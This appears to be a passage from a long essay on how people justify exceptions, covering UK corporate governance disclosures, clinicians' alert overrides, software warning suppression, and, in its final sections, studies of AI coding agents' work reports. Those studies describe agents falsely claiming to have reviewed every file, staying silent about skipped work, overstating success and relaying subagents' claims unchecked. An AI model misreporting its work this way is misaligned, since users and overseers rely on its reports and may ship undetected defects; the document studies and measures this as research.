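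The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the fall primarily to pensions, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Of the 63 companies that disclosed a departure in 2023, 33 had only one, so at most those 33 could have reached full compliance by changing their pensions alone. The other 30 would still have had something to disclose, and some of the 33 must surely have departed from other provisions. The FRC also found fewer departures on the independence and tenure of chairs and on the membership of board committees. It said committee departures are often temporary and caused by a director leaving suddenly, so some of that decline may just reflect fewer sudden exits that year.

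Investors probably caused some of the compliance. In 2021 a few companies reported that more than 20% of votes had gone against their pay policy because of unaligned pensions. In 2024 companies told the FRC they feared shareholders would vote against them if they explained a departure from the Code, and the FRC acknowledged that proxy advisers and some investors have policies that follow the Code. The pressure seems to have changed what companies did about pensions as well as what they wrote. But a board that gives up a sensible arrangement to avoid a hostile vote also counts as complying, and we can't tell from the figures how often that happened.

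Proxy advisers do not always recommend voting against a company that misses a target. *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (Kelly, Ballabio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the adviser Glass Lewis handled a target, separate from the Code, for women to hold 40% of board seats. A third of FTSE 250 companies missed it, which led to 18 recommendations to vote against. Most of the companies that fell short therefore seem to have avoided such a recommendation, though this is weak evidence of how advisers treat departures from the Code itself.

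Concealment is the least likely explanation for the fall. If companies had begun hiding departures they used to disclose, the FRC should have found more undisclosed ones, but in 2024 it found only a small number, far fewer than the year before. However, the FRC works mainly from annual reports, so it can detect that a chair has stayed for twelve years but not that a board has exaggerated how carefully it considered its employees' interests. In March 2026, the FRC did warn that several companies in its reviews had claimed full compliance despite a clear departure. It added that such false claims make readers wonder what else in the report is inaccurate.

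### Whether the explanations got better

Companies became more open about their departures soon after the 2021 guidance, but there is no sign that their explanations improved. In 2022 the FRC again found only four good explanations. The eight provisions that companies departed from most often accounted for 102 departures that year, so fewer than 4% of departures had a good explanation, compared with 5% in 2020. The FRC's standard may have changed slightly between the two reviews.

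In many of the poor explanations in 2022, companies wrote that they now complied, or would by a certain date, without saying why they had departed. In 2023 the FRC complained of "unconvincing boilerplate reporting" and repeated that a timetable was not enough. Giving only a date is a predictable response to a list of five criteria, because a date is the easiest to supply and a company that gives one can feel that it has answered.

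After 2022 the FRC stopped reporting how many explanations it considered good, so later progress is hard to judge. When the FRC (2025) announced its 2025 review, it said companies were "increasingly providing clear, meaningful and context-specific explanations", but the review itself described some disclosures as narrow and unclear. A year later, the FRC said that quality was inconsistent and still needed to improve. The more favourable verdict in 2025 may reflect better explanations, but it may also reflect a change in which companies were giving them. Most pension departures had ended, so their often incomplete explanations were no longer included. The average had improved in a similar way in the earlier British study, when companies with poor explanations began to comply.

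The FRC also welcomes departures as evidence of flexibility, and welcomed the increase in 2022 for that reason. Its executive director of regulatory standards, Mark Babington, said in 2026 that the number of departures matters less than whether companies explain them clearly and convincingly. This is sensible, but the FRC publishes the number of departures every year and no longer publishes how many explanations were good.

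### The European Union and Mauritius

In April 2014 the European Commission issued a Recommendation on the quality of comply or explain reporting. It asked companies that departed from a provision to explain how and why they had done so, how they had made that decision, what they had done instead, and how this served the provision's aim. If the departure was temporary, it also asked them to say when they expected to comply.

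The FRC's criteria have no direct equivalent to that last request, which may be the most useful one for an agent's report because it would help a user distinguish files the agent chose to skip from files it forgot. However, the Recommendation was not binding, and it left national authorities to monitor companies' statements.

Mauritius's 2016 National Code of Corporate Governance replaced "comply or explain" with "apply and explain", under which organisations are to apply all eight of the code's principles and explain how they have done so. A company can no longer satisfy the code just by stating that it complied, because it has to describe its practice even where it follows the code.

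British companies already have a similar duty for the Code's principles, as distinct from its provisions, and their record suggests that it can produce empty text as well. One principle says that directors must promote the company's desired culture. In its 2024 review the FRC looked at what 100 companies wrote about this in their governance reports:

| What the governance report contained | Companies |
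|---|---|
| No direct reference to promoting the culture | 46 |
| A reference that did not concern the board | 22 |
| A reference to the board with no account of what it did | 28 |
| An account of what the board did | 4 |

Only four in 100 companies described what their directors had done where shareholders would expect to find it, though some may have covered the subject elsewhere in their annual reports. The FRC complained in 2025 that some companies simply repeated the Code's language. Requiring companies to account for everything prevents them from staying silent about a departure from the Code, but it also gives them many more paragraphs to fill. An agent told to explain how it reviewed each of 40 files might write 40 similar sentences, making the nine that matter harder to find.

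### Guidance, criticism and individual letters

The FRC's guidance probably made companies more candid. The FRC had singled out the pension provision for criticism, and the share of departures from it that companies declared rose from 16% to 43% in the first review after the guidance. But there was no comparison group, and some companies might have corrected their statements anyway as they got used to a Code that was new in the 2020 review.

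The guidance had less effect on the quality of explanations, perhaps because a regulator can more easily show that a company failed to disclose a departure than that its reason was weak. The listing rules clearly require companies to disclose departures, and an official can compare a pension figure with a compliance statement in minutes, but whether a rationale is "convincing" is a matter of opinion.

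The FRC's criticism also does individual companies very little harm. It names companies whose explanations it admires, such as Rolls-Royce and Admiral, but generally quotes or paraphrases the bad ones anonymously, so a board can recognise its own words while its shareholders may never know. In 2021 the FRC expected to gain more powers to act against companies that failed to explain a departure effectively, as part of its planned replacement by a new body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. It was still publishing its reviews as the FRC in November 2026, and in recent documents it relies on encouragement. British experience therefore doesn't show what penalties for poor explanations would do. Keay and others have argued for a public body to judge explanations, but the FRC only assesses a sample and doesn't rule on each company.

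The best evidence on criticism of individual companies comes from the United States, though it concerns a different kind of disclosure. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, review filings and write to companies whose disclosures seem inadequate. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies. Many letters concern risk factors, the part of an annual report where a company describes what could go wrong, often in terms that would fit any competitor.

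Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had not received an SEC comment letter. These companies changed their risk disclosures more in the following year if the SEC had written about risk factors to the industry leader, a close rival or many other companies in the industry. They also added more company-specific information. A regulator may therefore be able to improve many companies' disclosures by criticising a few, if other companies can see whom it criticised and why.

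The SEC does not choose companies at random, and a new danger facing a whole industry could both attract letters and lead companies to rewrite their risk sections. But the study compares companies with more and less exposure to the SEC's criticism, a comparison that the FRC's yearly figures don't allow. The study is the strongest support here for the idea that outside criticism makes boilerplate more specific. Such criticism may not work as well for departures from a governance code, because a company describing a risk does not have to defend a choice its board has made.

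## How people justify exceptions many times a day in medicine and software

A hospital doctor may have to give several explanations before finishing one patient's prescriptions, whereas a board has a year to prepare its own. Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, two drugs could interact dangerously. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and is often prompted to give a reason for overriding it. An agent that explains its omissions on every run is in a similar position, because it has to answer often, in the middle of other work, and somebody could check its answers against a detailed record.

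### What doctors enter

At two hospitals in Riyadh, every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients set off 323 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years, 95% of which doctors overrode. The software required doctors to choose from a menu, but one option was to select no reason, and they chose it for 38% of overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. Doctors could also type a reason, but they did so for about one in 300 overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

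Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied 291,890 overrides of these alerts at six US medical centres for veterans. Prescribers had to type a reason when the interaction was in the most serious category, but 53% of the fields were empty, possibly because the software accepted a space as an answer. Two pharmacists rated a reason as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to limit the harm. They found useful reasons for 20% of these overrides, or 43% of those with any text. Some of the text was sarcastic, according to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a summary of the study.

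These reasons did have a reader, because the software sent them to the pharmacist who checked the order. Prescribers commonly wrote that the patient had been taking the combination, often without saying whether it had caused problems. The pharmacist would have had to contact the prescriber to find out, and Grizzle and colleagues suspected that pharmacists let many such orders through for fear of "crying wolf" too often. In terms of the model described earlier, readers noticed the vagueness but rarely penalized it.

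Requiring a reason can at least get people to enter one. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports data from ten US healthcare organisations, where users overrode 91% of interaction alerts. Two of the organisations required a reason, and users there entered one for every override. At the other eight, users gave a reason for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

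But some of those reasons can't have been right. Seven of the ten menus included options that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and users chose such options almost 85,000 times, or about one in every 24 reasons given. The true number of careless choices is probably higher, because a user who clicks at random will sometimes hit a plausible option.

### Whether the reasons matched the record

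In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues compared doctors' reasons for overriding alerts with patients' charts at 36 practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the results may not hold for typical doctors. The table covers the overrides the researchers considered clinically appropriate.

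| Reason selected | Overrides | What the chart showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | The doctor ordered the test in time in 36% |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | The doctor adjusted or monitored the dose in 60% |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | Enough time had passed to support this in 81% |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | The notes contained a possible reason in 88% |

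When doctors justified an exception by promising to monitor the patient, they kept the promise barely a third of the time. Some may have meant to order the test and then forgotten, but a colleague who read the reason would have assumed that somebody was watching the patient. The doctors' claims about the past were more reliable. An agent that writes "I will return to these files later" is also making a promise, though people can check the log to see whether it did.

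The doctors in the last row gave no explanation, but in seven cases out of eight the notes suggested one. Someone who read only the override reasons would have been too suspicious of these doctors and too trusting of those who said they would monitor.

Staff physicians, the more experienced group, did not do what the reason they gave implied in 53% of cases, compared with 25% for other prescribers. The difference could arise because repetition wears people down, but senior doctors may also see different patients or leave the follow-up to others.

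### Warnings that are usually wrong

A decision can be sound even when the reason given for it is empty. Reviewers considered 79% of a sample of the Riyadh overrides appropriate, and Slight and colleagues considered 68% of theirs so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found figures from 29% to 100%. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert and each team wrote its own criteria.

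Many alerts are not useful to doctors. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant, though the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who sees about 13 irrelevant alerts for each relevant one has little reason to write a careful answer, and may stop reading closely enough to notice the one that matters.

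But removing irrelevant alerts may not be enough. The practices in the Harvard study had already cut many false alarms, and doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts about serious interactions, compared with about 5% of all alerts in Riyadh. The prescribers in the sample still broke most of their promises to monitor. None of these studies varied only the number of alerts, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of irrelevant warnings or readers who never follow up.

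### Menus and free text

The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert depend on how they are asked. In *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides*, Seidling, Paterno and colleagues (2010) compared two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions, one with a menu of reasons and the other with a text box. The reasons from the two systems matched in only 46% of cases. Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that were not on the menu, and often explained why they thought the alert was inappropriate. But they also wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways, which would make it hard to count how often they promised to monitor.

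Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, had 20 prescribers try both approaches in a simulation. The prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons with a menu. The new design also changed when and where the prompt appeared, so the menu may not account for all of the improvement. The simulation could not show whether prescribers would have done what they said.

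A menu can also steer people towards promising to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of overrides, doctors chose one of three options that put the work off: repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or discussing the matter with the patient. In Riyadh, most of the options recorded who had approved the override, but not why, so even a conscientious doctor could hardly have given a specific explanation without typing one.

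When a menu of reasons includes a text box for anything not listed, few people fill in the box. In the Harvard sample, doctors who chose "other" left it empty in 80 of 98 cases.

### Comments that nobody was reading

When doctors do type something, the most useful entries are often complaints about the alert. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. One alert warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor objected, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The rule went wrong whenever the potassium field contained a word instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed it, the alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474.

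Another doctor wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" in reply to an alert that recommended a beta blocker. Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the alert's rule did not recognise it as one. The comment is bad-tempered but specific, since it would be false for any patient who was not taking the drug. The more polite "Physician approved override" would be true for any patient whose doctor overrode an alert.

Comments led the researchers to faults in 75 of the group's 282 active alert rules. The tone of the comments predicted which rules were faulty better than their number, which was a poor predictor. When the researchers ranked rules by how many of their comments showed annoyance, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Nobody had been assigned to read the comments before this, and a student had noticed the angry ones by accident. The group now emails each day's comments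 to the team that maintains the alerts.

A language model can help when there are too many explanations to read. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee left 85,886 comments in one year. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to summarise 3,919 of them. Five experts rated its summaries about as accurate and useful as those of two physicians, and more complete. A user with hundreds of agent reports could look for patterns in the same way, such as an instruction that agents keep failing to follow for the same good reason. A summary is less suitable for finding a single dangerous omission.

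### A trial of written justifications for antibiotics

Most of these studies examine only what people write. In a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested whether having to write a justification changes what people do. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre, describes the trial and its follow-up.

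The researchers assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three measures, or to none. All the clinicians were taught the prescribing guidelines. The trial concerned illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as influenza and acute bronchitis. One measure prompted clinicians to write a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. Another suggested alternative treatments, and the third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

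Over 18 months, antibiotic prescribing fell in every group, but it fell significantly more among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions, and among those who received comparisons, than in the control group. The researchers then withdrew the measures and followed the clinicians for another year. The table shows the share of visits at which they prescribed antibiotics inappropriately.

| Measure | When it ended | A year later |
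|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group's advantage over the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. About a third of that change came from continued improvement in the control group. These figures come from raw rates, but the researchers' significance tests adjusted for some clinicians receiving more than one intervention.

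This is the best evidence here that often requiring people to explain their decisions can change their behaviour as well as their paperwork. The prompt may have worked because it appeared only when a clinician was about to do something usually wrong, unlike an alert that appears with almost every order. It may also have made clinicians think about having to defend the decision, as the accountability experiments suggest. But it could simply have made antibiotics more trouble to prescribe. That effect might not carry over to an agent, which writes reasons easily.

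A smaller trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three measures and found that none had a significant effect on prescribing for illnesses that antibiotics do not help. Prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, who had each completed an educational module. That left little room for any one measure to do better than the rest.

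Clinicians returned to old habits once nobody asked them for justifications, but this matters less for an agent, since a user can include the request in every task with almost no effort. The effect of peer comparison lasted better in the larger trial, perhaps because, as the researchers suggested, careful prescribing had become part of how clinicians saw themselves. That effect may fade too, since in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a programme of education and peer feedback cut prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits, but the rate rose to 28.9% after the feedback stopped.

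### Patients excluded from payment targets

Family doctors in the UK have had money at stake when they justify exceptions. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, pays practices for meeting targets such as controlling patients' blood pressure. A practice can exclude a patient from a target for an accepted reason. The examples in *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* include patients who are terminally ill, already take the highest dose they can tolerate, or have not responded to three invitations.

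Suppose 80 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure meet the target. If the practice excludes ten of the other 20, its score rises from 80% to 89% without any change in anyone's health.

The scheme did not limit the number of exclusions, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes outside inspections as incomplete and of unknown effectiveness. Even so, most practices excluded few patients. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* puts the median rate below 6% after the first year, and *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* reports that a typical practice excluded about 8% of eligible patients from the annual dementia review. These typical rates do not show what the worst practices did. Practices with unusually high or low rates had to get their data verified, which may have discouraged the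 most obvious abuse.

*Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores* raises the possibility that when doctors failed to meet a target for a patient, they excluded the patient for that reason. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, which summarises earlier reviews, concludes that doctors could game the system. It adds that older, poorer and sicker patients were slightly more likely to be excluded, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. The deaths are weak evidence of misuse, though, because terminal illness is an accepted reason for exclusion. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* points out that an exclusion can reflect either good care or gaming.

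An inspector would need to examine individual cases to tell the two apart, and some reasons are easier to check than others. Three unanswered invitations should appear in the practice's records, while a judgement that a patient is unsuitable for treatment depends more on the doctor's opinion.

### Silenced warnings and skipped tests

Programmers make similar exceptions. A static analysis tool checks code without running it and warns of likely errors. A developer who thinks a warning is wrong can silence it with a setting or an annotation in the code, and can add a comment saying why. *Quieting the Static* (2023) examines why developers silence warnings. It notes that false alarms are a key reason many developers avoid these tools, which resembles the doctors' complaint about irrelevant alerts. It also says that evaluations of the tools have largely overlooked silenced warnings, and there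 is little evidence on how often developers record a reason or how good the reasons are.

One advantage of an annotation over a reason in a hospital database is that the next person to edit the code is likely to see it. But an annotation can go out of date. "This value is never empty" may be true when a developer silences the warning and false a year later, after someone has changed another part of the program.

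Developers can also skip a test, or mark it as one they expect to fail. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation* (2015) describes how OpenWorm, a project to simulate a microscopic worm, used skipped tests in its planning. Contributors wrote some tests before anyone had collected the necessary biological data, and skipped them until the data arrived. The reason for each omission therefore implied when it should end, unlike a reason such as "not relevant".

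The project could also measure its progress as the share of all its written tests that passed. A skipped test then still counts as unfinished work, whereas a patient whom a family doctor excludes is left out of the calculation. An agent can report unread files either way. It can write "I reviewed 31 of the 40 files", which shows that nine were not reviewed, or "I reviewed all 31 files in scope", which makes the same review look complete.

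## What AI agents' reports leave out

Doctors often have to answer a prompt when they override an alert, but agents usually don't when they skip a file, so the user may learn about the gap only if the agent's report mentions it. Smyth and colleagues measured how often reports disclose such gaps, using a test called OverclaimBench.

### Five reviews with planted defects

In each of the five tasks, the agent had to examine a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each folder.

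| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stored and returned |
| Security review of a company's infrastructure settings | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4, including a function that checked permission only for the first account |
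| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reported success while failing |

The study tested 12 models. Eight were commercial models running in their own companies' software, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. The other four were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

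A program used the logs to identify which files each agent had touched. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified it. Smyth and colleagues repeated each classification eight times, and all eight agreed for 91% of the incomplete reviews. Most disagreements were about whether a report was silent or made a false claim, so they barely affect the share that was misleading. Human readers might still have disagreed with the model's classifications.

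### How agents described incomplete reviews

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In those runs, they claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the unread files 27.5% of the time, and disclosed them 19.6% of the time. The table gives the same split for each model, as a share of its runs with unread files.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Disclosed | Silent | Overclaimed |
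|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
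| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, but in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but usually didn't mention that it had left material unread. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the unread material or falsely claimed to have read everything. A developer who counted only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 well ahead of Opus 5, although Opus 5 disclosed unread material more often.

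In these runs, the claim "I reviewed every file" was more likely to be false than true. There were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, because agents touched every file in only 366 runs.

### A question about scope was not enough

The agents were asked about scope in their prompts, so each report had an obvious place to mention unread files. Most agents used that space to claim full coverage or to list what they had done.

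In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not put its text in the model's context. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of the same task. It wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

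An agent can truthfully answer a question about scope by describing only what it covered. Asking "Which files did you not open?" makes this harder, because the agent has to either list files or claim that it opened them all. OverclaimBench did not test this narrower question. It also did not include runs without the question about scope, so asking about scope may have raised disclosure from an even lower level.

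### What the gaps hid

Smyth and colleagues also checked which planted defects each agent reported.

| Coverage, and how the agent described it | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete and silent | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete and overclaimed | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete and disclosed | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that overstated how much they had read missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The gaps in their reading probably caused this, rather than the false claims themselves. When all the lines needed to recognise a defect were in an agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when any of those lines were missing.

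Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but this may be because disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. When an agent discloses a gap, the user also knows there is something left to check. A user who reads "I reviewed all 40 files" has no reason to look further and may release the program with a flaw in it.

Even a good disclosure can lead a user to check the wrong files. In one release check, Opus 5 explained that it had read about 100 files in full, giving priority to those that handled money or permissions, and had only searched the rest for particular problems. This explanation passes the swap test, and it was accurate, since all 54 unopened files belonged to the groups it had only searched. The agent still missed two of the four defects, both in files it had read in full, so a user who followed up only on the unread files would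 not have found them.

Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one file containing a defective proof. Some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Nobody could disprove that claim from a log, because the model had received the whole file.

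### Handing the work to other agents

An agent can cover more files by giving batches of them to other agents (subagents). Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half. The last row of the table is derived from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
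|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made misleading reports less likely overall because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it. Among incomplete reviews, the increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models. The GPT models had misled the user in more than nine in ten incomplete reviews even without subagents.

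Disclosures fell from 66 to 12. The drop may be partly due to the same effect that improved the averages in the British company study. If subagents completed most of the runs that would have disclosed a gap, the remaining runs would show fewer disclosures even if no model had become less likely to disclose. The coordinating agent may also lack information about the gap, since it often works from its subagents' summaries. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

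### How far these rates apply

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, with large folders and defects whose evidence was spread over several files, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

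The study used only five tasks, and rates varied widely between them. A model might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested, so the researchers used ordinary-sounding prompts to try to avoid this. They argue that the true rates are higher if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but did not test this.

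### False claims in ordinary coding sessions

Real work is less controlled but more varied. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They compared the claims in one report from each of 435 sessions with the earlier conversation and log. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could establish, but not solely because a test was absent.

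At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

This figure isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's rates because it covers finished as well as unfinished jobs and includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis of a bug. It also excludes reports that don't mention a gap but make no false claim.

Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 339 claims to see what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category.

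| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "All changes are in place" when some of the text boxes it had to replace with menus were still there |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without establishing that it was the cause |
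| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent claimed that a code change included its fix, although the change had been merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The largest subtype, at 32.4% of all the claims, was overstated completeness, in which the agent claims to have covered a whole set but missed part of it, such as saying "I reviewed all 40 files" after skipping some. The true share may differ because the collection contains only errors that users noticed, and a skipped file is harder to notice than an old text box left on a page.

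Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one session the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for was still pending. A user who saw the tests pass would have had good reason to believe the report.

After a challenge, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. But the false report did not cause all of this time and dissatisfaction. Some of the time went to finishing work the user would have needed anyway, and broken software annoys users even when the agent describes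 it candidly.

### Catching false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the log. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
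|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. In one case, the agent had reported that an installation command created a file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

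A check on this scale would be small enough for a developer to run on every report, and would greatly raise the chance of discovering an overclaim. Like the claim-tracing tools described earlier, it would be much less useful for finding omissions, because it starts from the claims in the report.

### What a short report can safely leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions. Across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

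Most of what these reports left out was probably harmless. An agent lists folders, opens the same file twice and retries commands that failed because of typos. A user who asked for a security review doesn't need to know this, and a report that described all 59 actions would just repeat the log. But leaving out requested work that the agent skipped can mislead the user, who will assume the agent did it. A user who reads "I reviewed 31 of the 40 files and did not open the nine in the vendor folder" knows exactly what the review covered, even though the sentence mentions hardly any actions.

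The 9.4% figure does not measure how often agents hid the fact that they had skipped work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs, so they could find actions that an agent took but did not mention. If an agent never opened a file, the log has no action to compare with the report.

Their count of claims is more relevant. Only about 5% of claims concerned something the agent had not done, or roughly one for every five reports. Some of these were probably reassurances, such as "I did not modify the config", which disclose no gap. Nobody counted how many sessions contained skipped work, so the figure doesn't show how often agents disclose it. But it does suggest that agents seldom mention what they left undone unless asked.

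The study also found a pattern that might explain some overclaims. Agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they abandoned 27.7% of its steps. Their reports tended to match the log when they followed the plan, but resembled the plan more the further they departed from it. An agent that planned to read 40 files and read 31 might therefore describe a review of all 40. The measure is coarse, though, because it sorts steps into six types, such as reading and writing, and doesn't distinguish between files.

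Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims by having a model judge whether the log supported each one. The model rejected 35.3% of the claims. But a human coder who checked 99 of its verdicts agreed with only 56% of them, little better than chance. The model had accepted 66 of these 99 claims, and the coder accepted 36. In one rejected claim, an agent had written "All tests pass" when the log showed only searches through the test files.

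The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. It isn't directly comparable to Yang and colleagues' similar figure of 37%, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of reports. The failed check shows why developers should compare a model's verdicts with human ones before using it to review agents' reports.

### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent described its own work inaccurately, including by claiming to have covered more than it had. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm item by item that a task was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer used the feature, it failed because the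 database lacked a column.

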